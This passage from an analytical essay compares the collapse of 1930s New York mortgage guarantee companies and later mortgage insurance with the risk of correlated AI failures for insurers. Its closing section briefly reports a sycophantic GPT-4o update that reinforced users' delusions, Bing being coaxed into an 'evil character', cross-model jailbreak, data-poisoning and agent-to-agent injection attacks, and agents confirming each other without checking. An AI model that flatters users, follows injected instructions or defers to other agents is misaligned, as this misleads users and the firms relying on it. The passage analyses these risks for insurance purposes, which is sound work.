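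The size of the change in New York is also hard to explain by bad luck on individual loans. If each of the 141,026 loans had independently had a 3% chance of default, about 4,200 would have defaulted, give or take a hundred or so, but 52,962 did. Either something had made nearly all the loans riskier at once, or the companies had been making far worse loans than before.

### Inflated appraisals and bad loans

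There is good evidence that the mortgage insurers had been making worse loans. The main official inquiry was by Alger (1934), a commissioner the governor had appointed to examine the Insurance Department and the companies. According to his findings, quoted by Finkelstein and Clarke, in many cases the appraiser knew how large a loan the borrower wanted and seemed to have simply multiplied it by one and a half. This made the loan look like two-thirds of the building's value, whatever the building was worth. Competition encouraged this, since borrowers went to whichever company would lend the most, and senior officers pressed their appraisers not to be too cautious.

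Alger and other investigators also found that companies had replaced good mortgages in the certificate pools with bad ones. Snowden adds that the companies used certificates to sell loans they could not sell whole and to raise money for loans already in default. Van Schaick gave the district attorney evidence of worse conduct at some firms, including transfers of property to officials' favourites for less than it was worth.

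Swapping loans seriously wronged the certificate holders, but it explains little of the collapse. Group certificates had the worst record, with 82% of their principal in default, compared with 46% for whole loans. If group certificates had defaulted at the same rate as whole loans, the total in default would have been $62 million, or about 6%, lower. Even that probably overstates the effect of the swaps, because moving an already bad loan into a pool mainly changed who would bear the loss if the guarantor failed.

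If every category, including single-mortgage certificates, had defaulted at the whole-loan rate, defaults would have totaled $841 million. Even with a 50% recovery, the loss would have been more than twice the industry's capital. But this does not show how honest lending would have performed, because the whole loans presumably had inflated appraisals too.

The effect of honest appraisals depends on how far property prices fell. Herbert Frey bought a share in a $115,200 mortgage. If an honest appraiser had valued the building at $172,800, the loan would have been two-thirds of its value. The industry could survive as long as it recovered 83% of its defaulted loans, or about $96,000 for this mortgage. The building could therefore have lost almost 45% of its value before losses of that size ruined the guarantor. If the appraiser had worked backward from the loan and the building was really worth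 $130,000, a 26% fall would have been enough. Unpaid taxes, missed interest and legal costs would reduce both margins.

Honest lending should also have prevented some of the defaults. If it had halved them, the break-even recovery rate would have dropped to 66%, and prices would have had to fall by about 56% to use up the capital. New York prices may not have fallen that far. Real estate bonds recovered about half their face value. That would imply that prices fell by two-thirds if the original loans had been for two-thirds of an honest valuation, but many were not. So careful lending with the same capital might have kept some companies solvent in the end, but it would not have given them cash in 1933.

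Alger's proposals mostly concerned the quality of individual loans. He wanted to limit a guaranteed mortgage to two-thirds of the appraised value and require the property's net income to be at least one and a half times the interest. He also proposed capping the annual interest on any one mortgage at half a percent of the company's capital and surplus. At 6% interest, this would limit each loan to about 8% of capital and surplus. The cap would protect a company from one disastrous loan, but the company could still guarantee tens of thousands of mortgages in one city.

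### Principal that fell due too soon

The companies' capital could have covered the $67 million of missed payments for a time, but not the principal. Most loans lasted three to five years, so roughly a quarter of the $2.8 billion, or about $700 million, would fall due each year. Even if the companies could have sold all their assets at full value, their capital would have repaid about three months of the principal falling due.

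Finkelstein and Clarke consider the short loans a primary cause of the collapse and contrast them with the loans of foreign mortgage banks such as France's Crédit Foncier. Its loans typically ran for twenty or thirty years, and borrowers repaid some principal every year, so little or nothing was left to refinance at the end. The bank's investors held bonds they could sell on an exchange. Finkelstein and Clarke found no comparable collapse of mortgage investments in any other large country, though they thought the depression was at least as severe abroad. Chile's land bank did default on its foreign bonds, but the cause was the peso's fall against the dollar, not missed payments by its borrowers.

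The comparison is suggestive, but Finkelstein and Clarke give other reasons for the difference. Mortgages were less common in Europe, families stayed in their homes for generations, and builders had put up fewer new and experimental buildings. Foreign governments also regulated mortgage lending more closely. Gradual repayment helps with more than refinancing, because it also leaves a smaller debt on the building if prices fall.

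A company that is short of cash but has enough assets to cover its debts can recover if its creditors wait. The guarantee companies might have been short only of cash if their mortgages eventually returned more than 83 to 88% of principal. The slow repayments under the Mortgage Commission are consistent with this, but also with much larger losses, because many plans postponed the principal or cut the interest. The estimate for real estate bonds suggests insolvency, although it dates from the middle of the depression, when buildings were unusually hard to sell.

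In either case, the shortage of cash was itself a common shock, because households and lenders across the market wanted their money at the same time. A borrower whose building was still full of tenants could default only because nobody would renew the loan. Premise 2 is right that the defaults shared a cause, but there were at least two: falling property incomes and the disappearance of new credit.

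### What stricter supervision could have changed

The Insurance Department's forbearance may have harmed people who bought certificates after the companies began delaying repayments. But it can explain only a small part of the shortfall, because the companies had already taken on the risk. Guarantees peaked at $2.87 billion in 1930, when the companies had $204 million in capital. If the department had preserved all of that capital, the companies would have needed to recover 81% of the defaulted principal instead of 83%.

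Earlier supervision could have mattered much more, because a limit on guarantees in proportion to capital would have slowed the insurers' growth in the 1920s. But the limit would have had to be far below what people at the time thought reasonable, as a 1927 debate among insurers shows.

### The lenders that survived

Life insurance companies survived the same depression, although they held nearly 15% of the country's nonfarm mortgage debt in 1930, or about $5.5 billion. Their share had grown by 1940. If a common fall in real estate values ruined the guarantee companies, the life insurers' survival still needs explaining.

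Diversification partly explains why the large life insurers fared better than New York's mortgage insurers. The life insurers lent in every region, on farms as well as city buildings, and they also held investments other than mortgages. In contrast, 99% of the loans behind New York's mortgage certificates were in the city or adjoining counties. But lending in many regions gave only limited protection in a national depression, since real estate bonds and building and loan associations failed in many cities.

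Diversification did little to protect the National Surety Company, a large insurer that guaranteed mortgage-backed securities alongside many other lines of business. Rose (2018), in *Financial crises at insurance companies*, finds that losses on these guarantees led to a crisis in 1933. Policyholders in other lines then demanded refunds of premiums for cover they had not yet used, which amounted to a run on the company. It owed these policyholders refunds and also lost the future income they would have provided. The state reorganised the company to keep its other business going.

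Funding probably mattered more than correlation. A life insurer's main obligation is to pay when policyholders die, and deaths do not depend on New York apartment prices. It collects premiums for years before most claims, so it can hold a mortgage until the borrower recovers or the building can be sold. A guarantee company faced a claim with each default and had to pay it from a much smaller fund, which was at least partly invested in other mortgages.

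Life insurers had also tended to lend more cautiously. Snowden notes that the major institutions usually lent no more than half of a property's value, so a building could lose half its value before the principal was at risk. Their survival is therefore evidence for the value of careful underwriting as well as diversification and patient funding, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the three.

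They also had help from the federal government. In less than three years, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which Congress created in June 1933, exchanged $2.7 billion of its own bonds for delinquent home mortgages. Life insurers handed over more than $700 million of these mortgages, equal to about 13% of their 1930 nonfarm mortgage holdings. Snowden concludes that the programme restored the major lenders' balance sheets but did not address the guarantee companies' problems. It would have been poorly suited to New York's certificates because it refinanced homes, which secured only 8% of the money behind the certificates.

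The slump also strained lenders that survived it. Mutual savings banks in Massachusetts were still accumulating foreclosed property in 1937. Until 1940 the value of that property equalled about two-thirds of their surplus capital, which left even these conservative lenders little room for further losses.

### What insurers thought in 1927

The guarantors had discussed some of these dangers before the collapse. In *Guaranteeing First Mortgage Real Estate Bonds*, a talk to the Casualty Actuarial Society, Greve (1927) argued that surety companies should not be in the mortgage business. He was president of the Prudence Company, which spent about $500,000 a year on appraisals. He said surety companies lacked enough capital and the staff to inspect buildings and watch borrowers. He added that they got the worst loans, because borrowers came to them only after life insurers, savings banks and firms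 like his own had turned them down.

McConnell (1927), a vice president of the Maryland Casualty Company, replied on behalf of the surety companies in a paper with the same title. He wrote that his company required the lender to limit each loan to 65% of the property's true value, and that it checked the figures independently. It also made the lender promise to reimburse it for losses, and it reinsured 75 to 80% of each risk.

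These precautions would have worked well against isolated bad loans but were less useful in a general collapse, when the lender that had promised reimbursement would be in trouble too. Reinsurance would help only if the reinsurers were not exposed to the same mortgages, and McConnell does not say who the reinsurers were. Snowden counts only six national surety companies guaranteeing such investments, and some had stopped writing new policies by 1927 because they had reached capacity.

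Greve and McConnell disagreed about who should guarantee mortgages but agreed on how much capital the business needed. Greve called guarantees of twenty times capital and reserves "a conservative ratio", and McConnell's company would deal with lenders whose loans were up to twenty times their capital and surplus. At that ratio, a company that lost half the principal on each defaulted loan would be insolvent once 10% of the loans it guaranteed had defaulted.

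Greve had reasons for his confidence. One company had lent $220 million to small homeowners over twenty years and lost only $20,000. Another had sold $160 million of mortgages in the previous year and lost $125,000 on foreclosures. Prudence had lost nothing, though it had operated for only about seven years. It avoided lending too much on one kind of building or in one part of a city. Greve knew bad times would bring some losses and said his company kept a reserve for them.

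Greve also thought that property prices and rents were probably at their peak. He believed most American cities had too many hotels and office buildings, and Prudence had stopped lending on both. When an actuary asked whether a default on one bond issue could bankrupt a surety company, Greve cited the enormous fall in some Florida property values and replied that the company would suffer a substantial loss but survive. Nobody in the recorded discussion asked what would happen if many issues defaulted together. Greve's $14 million guarantee fund was partly invested in first mortgages, which he considered the safest investment known.

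The debate suggests that some of the people most exposed to a fall in prices foresaw one, but they considered its effect on particular buildings and cities, not on the guarantee fund as a whole. Lunt, looking back, thinks the surety companies' loss records justified their entry into the business, although more fundamental considerations might have made them hesitate. Those records came almost entirely from years when borrowers could renew their loans and companies could sell foreclosed buildings for decent prices. Prudence failed in 1934, a year after National Surety's crisis, so neither side's preferred kind of guarantor proved safe.

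### How much correlation explains

Correlated defaults explain most of the failure, in the sense that the companies would probably have survived without them. If the companies lost half the principal on each bad loan, capital of 6.5% could cover defaults on 13% of guarantees, about four times Home Title's early rate. Careless lending alone could conceivably have produced that many defaults at a few reckless firms, but it is a poor explanation for a 60% default rate across 18 firms when banks, building and loan associations and bond issuers were also failing. The slump also increased the loss on each default. If defaults had been scattered, a company could have sold each building in a normal market and lost much less than half the principal.

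Correlated defaults alone were not enough to cause the failures, however. Companies with four times as much capital might have survived even a 50% recovery rate, and longer loans would have given the rest more time. Inflated appraisals left less protection against a fall in prices and almost certainly added to the number of defaults, though it is impossible to tell from the surviving figures by how much. Loan swapping and the leniency of 1931 and 1932 affected who lost money more than whether the companies failed.

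Premise 2 is therefore largely correct if it means that a common shock ruined companies that had only enough capital for scattered losses, but wrong if it means that sound insurers were simply unlucky. The main uncertainty is the final recovery rate, which would show whether the companies were deeply insolvent or had mainly run out of cash.

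## Mortgage insurance after its return in 1957

In 1957 a private company in Milwaukee began insuring mortgages, twenty years after New York's legislative committee had called for a ban on the business. The federal government had entered it in 1934. Both faced the risk that had ruined the guarantee companies, a general depression in real estate. According to Herzog (2009), in *History of Mortgage Finance With an Emphasis on Mortgage Insurance*, Alger wrote in his inquiry that anyone who considered the matter must have seen that heavy losses would come from such a depression. Herzog, an actuary, thinks mortgage insurance therefore violates the basic concept of insurance, the pooling of independent risks. If he is right, redesigning the insurance could not make the defaults independent. It could only reduce what the insurer had to pay when they came, or increase the money it had available to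 pay.

### The Federal Housing Administration

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934, insures private lenders against default by homebuyers. At first it charged half a percent of the loan a year, the same as the guarantee companies, and covered nearly all of the lender's loss. The main change was to the loan, which now required borrowers to put down at least 20% of the home's value and repay the whole debt in instalments over up to 20 years. They no longer had to find a new lender every few years, which removed one of the two shared causes of default in the 1930s.

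The FHA's Mutual Mortgage Insurance Fund grouped similar loans and kept a separate account for each group. If a group's losses exceeded its premiums, a general reinsurance account, which began with $10 million from another federal agency, paid the difference. If losses were low, borrowers got some of their premiums back. Those who took out loans in 1965 and ended them in 1980 received almost half of their premiums. If losses had been worse, the fund could have used that money to pay claims. In effect, its customers supplied its capital, and it did not have to offer shareholders a return.

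By the end of 1954 the FHA had insured 2.9 million mortgages, and lenders had foreclosed on only 9,253 of the properties, about 0.3%. But the guarantee companies had also had an excellent record before 1930, and the FHA's losses later rose sharply. The FHA eventually paid claims on about 17% of the loans that the fund insured in 1985. Under a separate programme that accepted down payments as low as $200, it paid claims on more than 36% of the loans made in 1970.

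The fund survived the 1980s with more than $8 billion of capital. In 1991 the government added half a percent a year to the premium on new 30-year loans, on top of an upfront charge of 3.8%. Herzog considers the increase unnecessary, since claims on the later loans were lower than the government's accountants first predicted. The increase still shows that a public insurer can charge future customers for past losses, but only up to a point. Applications fell by 28% between April and August 1991 as safer borrowers turned to private insurers.

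### How the private insurers differed from the guarantee companies

Max Karl, a former real estate lawyer, founded the Milwaukee company, the Mortgage Guaranty Insurance Corporation (MGIC). It approved applications within a day or two, compared with four to six weeks at the FHA, and charged about half as much. In 1972 it insured $7.5 billion of new loans, more than the FHA, and was paying no more than $2 million a year in claims.

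The new insurers took on riskier loans than their predecessors. Browne (1979), in *Private Mortgage Insurance*, notes that insured borrowers could get loans for up to 95% of a home's value, whereas the guarantee companies' official limit had usually been two-thirds. A borrower with a 95% loan could owe more than the home was worth if prices fell by just over 5%. Insurers and regulators relied on several safeguards to offset the added risk.

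A mortgage insurance policy usually covers only the first 20 to 30% of the loan balance, according to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Bhutta and Keys, 2018), a study of the industry. In Herzog's example, a buyer puts down $7,000 on a $100,000 house, and the insurer covers the first $13,000 of any loss after foreclosure. The lender, or whoever has bought the loan, bears the rest. The guarantee companies, by contrast, had owed investors the entire principal when the loan fell due, even if the building was still worth more than the debt.

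Partial cover limits the insurer's loss on each default, but it protects the insurer less in a slump than it seems to, because the insurer covers losses before the lender does. Bhutta and Keys cite research on the housing downturn of the early 1990s, when losses on loans of at least 95% of a home's value averaged more than 30% of the unpaid balance, enough to use up the cover.

**The contingency reserve.** An insurer that covers events causing many claims at once can mistake the extra premiums from quiet years for profit. State rules now make mortgage insurers set much of that money aside. Wisconsin's rule requires an insurer to add at least 50% of its net earned premiums to a contingency reserve each year, or more if a formula based on its required capital gives a higher figure. States generally require insurers to keep each contribution for ten years. That is longer than an ordinary recession,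 but housing slumps can be more than ten years apart. An insurer could have released all its contributions from the early 1990s before prices fell in 2007.

New York had never limited how much the guarantee companies could guarantee relative to their capital. Its current law, as published by the New York State Senate, limits a mortgage insurer's total liability, net of reinsurance, to 25 times its policyholders' surplus. An insurer above the limit cannot write new business. Most states have a similar cap.

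Most states also bar mortgage insurers from selling other kinds of insurance (Jaffee 2006, *Monoline Restrictions, with Applications to Mortgage Insurance and Title Insurance*). Wisconsin currently requires an insurer with other lines to keep its mortgage business in a segregated account instead. Both approaches help prevent a repeat of the National Surety crisis, in which losses on mortgage guarantees endangered customers who had bought unrelated cover. But an insurer that sells only mortgage insurance has no other premiums to draw on when house prices fall.

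Unlike the guarantee companies, a modern mortgage insurer does not make or sell the loans it insures. The industry's trade association described insurers as a "second set of eyes" that would check each loan because their own money was at risk.

Much of this checking was for the benefit of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies chartered by Congress that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee securities backed by them. Their charters require private insurance, or another form of protection, on loans for more than 80% of a home's value. Between 2001 and 2007, about 60 to 70% of private policies covered loans the two companies guaranteed.

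### How much capital the cap required

The modern cap of 25 to 1 is much looser than the 20 to 1 that Greve called conservative in 1927, because it applies only to the insured part of each loan, while Greve counted the whole loan. If an insurer covers 25% of each loan, the cap allows it to insure loans worth 100 times its capital.

In practice, insurers held more than the minimum. Industry figures in Bhutta and Keys imply that at the end of 2006 insurers had about $17.5 billion of capital against $158 billion of risk, or about $9 of risk for each dollar of capital. The table compares them with the guarantee companies. It assumes that modern policies cover 25% of the loan and that a default uses all the cover, while a guarantee company loses half the principal on a default.

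| | Guarantee companies, 1932 | Modern insurer at the 25:1 cap | Modern industry, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital as a share of the amount insured | 6.5% | 4% | 11% |
| Capital as a share of all principal on the loans | 6.5% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Defaults that would use up the capital | 13% of loans | 4% of loans | 11% of loans |

By this measure, the industry entered the 2007 slump no better prepared than the guarantee companies had been in 1932. But the comparison leaves out future premiums, which gave the modern insurers an advantage. They earned $3.6 billion in premiums in 2006, 2.3% of the amount insured, and most borrowers would keep paying in a slump. Foreclosure also takes time, so claims arrive over several years. The guarantee companies had earned only half a percent and faced demands for principal almost immediately.

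### The slump of the 1980s

The insurers' first serious test came in the early 1980s. Claims had been negligible for so long that some companies saw themselves as providing a service to lenders more than managing risk, and nearly all charged about the same as MGIC. By 1984, half of the loans they insured were for more than 90% of the home's value. Some insurers had also concentrated on oil and gas states, where builders had overbuilt and home prices fell when energy prices did.

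The industry's claims and expenses exceeded its premiums in every year from 1982 to 1989, and it lost more than $5.7 billion on claims between 1985 and 1989. Fourteen companies were writing new policies in 1980, and nine in 1994.

A surprising share of the trouble came from one customer, Equity Programs Investment Corporation (EPIC), which bought homes from builders, rented them out, and sold investors shares in the partnerships that owned them. It had 20,804 houses and condominiums in 31 states, and nine insurers had covered more than $1 billion of its mortgages. Every loan depended on EPIC, which by one estimate needed its homes to gain at least 8% a year in value. In August 1985 it defaulted on $1.2 billion of mortgages and related securities, leaving the insurers with potential losses of up to $400 million. A limit on how much an insurer could cover in one city would not have caught the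 problem, because the homes were spread across the country but had the same owner.

Ticor Mortgage Insurance had an estimated $165 million at stake with EPIC and heavy exposure to the energy states. It stopped taking applications in September 1985, and a California court ordered its liquidation in 1988. Its creditors eventually received about 80% of what it owed them. The court also cancelled lenders' cover on roughly 203,000 loans whose borrowers were up to date on their payments.

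Ticor's parent was the country's largest title insurer. When the trouble began, it got the state's permission to separate the mortgage business from the rest of the group. Fannie Mae and other creditors complained that this improperly shielded the group's other money from their claims. The separation only partly protected the title business. The parent was still so weak afterwards that a competitor had to rescue it in 1991.

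MGIC's difficulties came partly from its owner. Baldwin-United, a piano maker turned financial conglomerate, bought MGIC in 1982 with nearly $600 million of borrowed money and went bankrupt the next year. MGIC also lost heavily on EPIC and in the energy states. In 1985 its managers and the life insurer Northwestern Mutual put $255 million into a new MGIC, which kept 20% of the risk on the old policies. Swiss reinsurers took the other 80% and suffered substantial losses. In this case the risk spread to companies with business elsewhere, as it does in hurricane insurance.

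Two other insurers, Verex and Investors Mortgage Insurance, stopped writing policies because their parent companies would not add capital. Verex still had a surplus after paying its claims. Ticor is the only insurer in Herzog's account of the decade that did not pay its creditors in full. The industry did far better than in 1933, but the slump was also much milder and hit some regions harder than others.

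### Underwriting before the 2007 slump

Eight companies were insuring mortgages when national house prices began to fall in 2006 and 2007. Bhutta and Keys used data on insurance applications, home loans and late payments to study what the companies had done just before. The insurers had barely performed the second check on loans that they were supposed to provide. They turned down more than 10% of applications in 1996 but less than 3% by the mid-2000s. Many let lenders approve policies on their behalf. From 2000 until January 2007, MGIC automatically insured any loan that Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software approved, and more than a quarter of the loans it insured from 2005 to 2007 fell outside its own published guidelines.

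Premiums did not reflect the growing danger either. They depended mostly on the size of the down payment and had barely changed since 1996. Insurers charged the same in every region, although they knew that some regions were much riskier. One insurer, PMI, published an index of the chance that house prices in each city would fall within two years. Its 2006 figure for San Diego was about 60%.

In 2007, as other investors were leaving the market, the number of new mortgage insurance policies for home purchases rose by nearly 50%. It grew faster in cities that had ranked as risky on PMI's index, and the number of policies for borrowers with both low credit scores and very small down payments nearly doubled. Many buyers had been avoiding mortgage insurance by taking out a second loan for the down payment. When lenders stopped offering those loans, the insurers regained that business.

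Bhutta and Keys blame the insurers' incentives, and give a simple model to show how they work. Suppose there is a probability φ of a slump in which every borrower defaults and lenders recover nothing. The insurer covers a share σ of total lending, B. If it has enough capital to pay in full, it breaks even by charging each borrower:

σφ/(1 − φ)

If its capital, W, is too small, it can lose no more than W in a slump. Its break-even price is then only:

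φW/((1 − φ)B)

Dividing the lower price by the higher one gives W/σB, the insurer's capital as a share of the amount it insures. An insurer at the 25-to-1 cap could therefore break even in this model by charging 4% of the proper price. Real premiums could not fall that far because they also had to cover ordinary claims and expenses. But a competitor that understands a shared risk may undercharge, just like one that overlooks it. It can profit from doing so because its policyholders would bear most of the loss.

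Customers would normally avoid such an insurer, but in this market the borrower paid the premium, the lender chose the insurer, and neither stood to lose much if it failed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did stand to lose a lot, but investors assumed that the government would support them, so the two companies had less reason to be careful.

There are other possible explanations. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may have pressed insurers to relax their standards, since loans that the two companies bought accounted for 90% of the growth in policies in 2007. But insurers had also become more lenient with loans too large for either company to buy, and those loans performed about as badly. PMI's accurate forecasts make incompetence an unlikely explanation. Insurers that knew they were failing might have gambled on new business to save themselves, but the growth began about six months before their share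 prices collapsed. Bhutta and Keys concede that some may have been gambling by late 2007. Their evidence makes a strong case that insurers knowingly took on more risk, but it is less clear about how much of the growth came from the insurers' own incentives and how much from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's.

### Losses and recoveries from 2007 to 2012

Insurers' losses in 2008 were more than twice their premiums, or over $7 billion if premiums were close to their 2006 level. PMI alone lost more than $3.5 billion between 2007 and its seizure, according to Claims Journal (2011).

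The contingency reserve was smaller than the rules were meant to produce. An insurer that saved half of its premiums for ten years at the 2006 rate would have built up about 11% of the amount it insured. Bhutta and Keys estimate that the industry kept about 18% of premiums, because claims and expenses took 65% and most of the rest probably went to shareholders. State regulators let many insurers increase dividends and buy back shares even in 2006 and 2007.

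Three of the eight insurers failed. In August 2011 Arizona's regulators ordered PMI's main insurance companies to stop writing policies, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suspended them three days later, as Inman (2011) reported. The state seized the main company in October, and the company then began paying 50% of each claim in cash and deferring the rest. Reed Smith (2011), a law firm that represented policyholders, compared this to the arrangement at Triad Guaranty, another insurer that had stopped writing policies. Republic Mortgage Insurance also paid half at first and later proposed to raise this to 60%, with the balance deferred until 2021, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *State Regulators Weigh RMIC Proposal to Increase Partial Payments*.

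Deferred claims can take many years to settle. PMI was still under its 2012 rehabilitation order in March 2026, when Idaho renewed the suspension of its licence (Idaho Department of Insurance, *Order Continuing Suspension of Certificate of Authority*, 2026).

Partial cover made these failures less damaging to policyholders than those of 1933. If an insurer paid half of a claim in cash on a $200,000 loan with 25% cover, the lender would be left waiting for $25,000. But policyholders still bore the losses beyond the cover. Bhutta and Keys cite an estimate that Freddie Mac lost an average of 28.7%, even after insurance, on liquidated 2007 loans with small down payments. The federal government had to take control of both Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae in 2008.

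Refusing claims also helped the five surviving insurers. In 2008 and 2009 the industry refused 20 to 25% of them, often by returning the premiums and cancelling the policy on the ground that the loan had never met the insurer's standards. By October 2010 the seven largest insurers had cancelled policies on about $6 billion of claims. Some of those loans were probably fraudulent, but lenders argued that the standards had been unclear, and insurers had kept collecting premiums from similar borrowers who did not default. Regulators, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also helped by letting weak insurers stay in business. This forbearance worked better than New York's had in 1931 and 1932, probably because the insurers still had years of premiums to collect and did not have to repay whole loans.

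The safeguards therefore reduced the damage from a common shock, but the industry still could not pay all its claims. Bhutta and Keys cite an estimate that the industry would have needed about twice its 2006 capital to withstand a large surge in defaults. They think a stricter capital requirement would have raised premiums and discouraged the riskiest policies.

### Rules and risk transfer since the crisis

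By 2018 companies in the market had adopted higher capital requirements and stricter underwriting standards of their own. Bhutta and Keys were not convinced these changes would last, because lenders still chose the insurer and insurers still had reason to compete on price.

State rules have changed slowly. The national association of state insurance regulators recently revised its model law, and Wisconsin proposed a version of it in 2024. Wisconsin's *Proposed Order of the Office of the Commissioner of Insurance* would keep the 25-to-1 cap, counting the contingency reserve as part of capital. The state could waive the cap for up to two years at a time. Insurers would keep half their premiums in reserve for 120 months, but could draw on the money in a year when losses exceeded 35% of premiums.

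Other parts of the draft address weaknesses from both the 1930s and the 2000s. Insurers could do no more than 20% of their business in any one metropolitan area, whereas nearly all the loans behind New York's certificates had been in or around one city. They generally could not count home mortgages as assets, so a fall in house prices would be less likely to shrink their capital as claims rose. They would also have to check a sample of the loans that lenders approved on their behalf.

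The draft would also ban reinsurance from companies that lenders own. Before the crisis, insurers passed roughly 20% of their premium income to reinsurers, some of which were owned by the lenders that sent the insurers business. Federal regulators later accused three insurers of using such deals as kickbacks. Such reinsurance does little to spread risk, because a slump that produces claims is also likely to weaken the lender.

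None of this is yet in force in Wisconsin. The state restarted the process, and in April 2026 the commissioner approved the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Revised Statement of Scope*, allowing work on a new draft to begin. The state plans to adopt only part of the model law, with higher minimum capital for new insurers and clearer rules on reinsurance. In New York, a bill from the 2025–26 session, the New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the insurance law*, also provides for a reserve of 50% of premiums, kept for 120 months.

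Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now have a way to pass on risk without a mortgage insurer. In a credit risk transfer, they pay investors to bear losses on a pool of mortgages. Like catastrophe bonds, these transfers bring in money from outside the insurance industry, and they avoid the incentive problems of an insurer with too little capital. Bhutta and Keys doubt whether investors would take on new risk during a slump, when lenders need the protection most. Mortgage insurers had the same problem, since their willingness and ability to write new policies had collapsed by 2009.

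## How one technical cause can make many AI deployments fail

Premise 3 is that AI harms can share a technical cause, meaning that one fault, attack or breakdown causes losses at many otherwise unrelated firms. A fault threatens an insurer only if it reaches many policyholders and causes them or their customers harm that the policies cover. Many of the faults in AI products so far have reached a great many users but caused little insured harm.

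*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways AI losses could accumulate. Its contributors come from insurers, AI companies and universities. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the report also gives reasons why the danger may be smaller than it looks.

### Defects in a shared model

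Most firms that build on a foundation model, a general AI model that supports many products, run it on the provider's servers, so a change to the model can affect all of them at once. If the new version is worse at reading contracts, every legal, property and accounting product that relies on it may start making mistakes on the same day. Some firms would lose money directly. Others would face lawsuits from customers who had relied on the output, and would claim on their professional or general liability policies.

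In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable. It withdrew the update a week later because many users found the model sycophantic, and it sometimes reinforced their delusions. Later that year Anthropic reported that three technical faults had degraded some of its Claude models' answers in August and September. One fault, which sent requests to wrongly configured servers, affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. The models kept answering during both episodes, so customers had no obvious sign that something was wrong.

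A provider can also change its customers' risks without making a mistake. When it retires a popular model, many businesses have to move to a replacement that may fail in different ways. A new model's capabilities can change the risk of a cyberattack even for firms that do not use AI. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

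AI providers offer several families of models, such as small fast ones and slower ones that reason at length. Trout and colleagues think this limits the damage from any one defect, because the families tend to fail in different ways.

### Outages at a provider

In an outage, the model gives no answers. Firms that depend on it lose sales or pay staff who cannot work, and they may claim for business interruption, usually under a cyber policy. These policies typically pay only for losses after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, so a short outage may disrupt thousands of firms without producing any valid claims.

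On 10 June 2025 a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT and the company's service for developers were partly unavailable for much of the day. According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a second provider ready as a backup. This works well against an outage, which software can detect within seconds, but the backup would not have switched on during the GPT-4o or Claude episodes.

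If the largest provider failed and all its customers switched to its rivals within minutes, the rivals might not have enough computers to serve them, and the failure could spread. Trout and colleagues want developers to adopt common rules for distributing this demand. They note that model providers do not yet have the big cloud companies' proven record of staying online.

### Attacks that work on many systems

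One method of attack may work on models from every provider, because the models have similar designs and training. Researchers have shown how to bypass the safeguards of many models, corrupt training data, and hide instructions in text so that one AI agent passes them to the next. An attacker could use such methods to steal customer records or redirect payments, and the victims would claim on their cyber or crime policies.

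With an attack, unlike an accidental defect, someone chooses the time and the targets. A criminal who finds a weakness has good reason to use it on as many firms as possible before anyone repairs it. But so far Trout and colleagues know only of demonstrations of such attacks, none of which persisted or caused a major loss. They attribute this partly to developers rebuilding large parts of their systems every few months, which removes old weaknesses.

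### Shared tools, data and cloud services

Two firms that use different models can still depend on the same software to connect those models to their records, or on the same cloud company to run them. Security researchers found a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have exposed confidential customer data. Many agents from different developers also connect to outside tools through one standard, the Model Context Protocol. Researchers found most of the recorded weaknesses before criminals had used them widely.

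Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. In October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's database services disrupted thousands of businesses, including several AI companies, for most of a day. Cyber insurers have studied such outages for years. AI adds to the risk mainly by making more of a firm's work depend on the cloud.

Shared data can do harm more slowly. If several developers train their models on a dataset with the same errors, or buy information from the same supplier, their products may give the same bad advice for months before anyone compares them.

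### Agents that set off failures in one another

The fifth mechanism is contagion, in which one firm's failure causes the next. One company's purchasing agent might accept a false price from a supplier's agent, place an order, and pass the price on to other agents, which then do the same. Each firm would lose money, but it might be very hard to tell whose agent was at fault and therefore whose liability insurer should pay.

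There are small examples of this. In early 2023, people persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. In a more recent experiment, two agents received the same scam message and both correctly judged it fake, but they then treated each other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently.

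Neither episode caused much loss, and Trout and colleagues report no lasting or catastrophic loss from this mechanism. They estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study it full-time. The comparison with flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another's sales and drive prices down within minutes, makes the mechanism plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than the others.

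### Concentration and correlation

Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of foundation model deployments. The figure is probably rough, because they also say that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of AI agents rely on the same three providers. They urge insurers to start.

Even an exact figure would show only how many firms depend on one supplier (concentration), not how much their losses tend to occur together (correlation). A thousand firms could use one model for different purposes and suffer unrelated mistakes at different times. And if twenty different models had learned the same mistake from the same data, the twenty firms using them could all make it.

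For the insurer with 10,000 policies, a 1-in-200 year produced about 5,050 claims when one event could hit half its policyholders. Suppose instead that the policyholders are split equally among three providers, each with an independent 1% chance of an event that produces claims from half its customers. The expected number of claims is the same, but a 1-in-200 year now has one such event and about 1,720 claims. That is still nearly fourteen times the 126 claims the insurer would face if all losses were independent. If the three providers share a weakness, one event can hit customers of all three, and the figure returns to 5,050.

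In *The AI resilience challenge*, a November 2026 report, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen argue that such shared weaknesses are a serious possibility. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes how they reached this view. University researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026, and the joint team then developed a framework for classifying AI risks.

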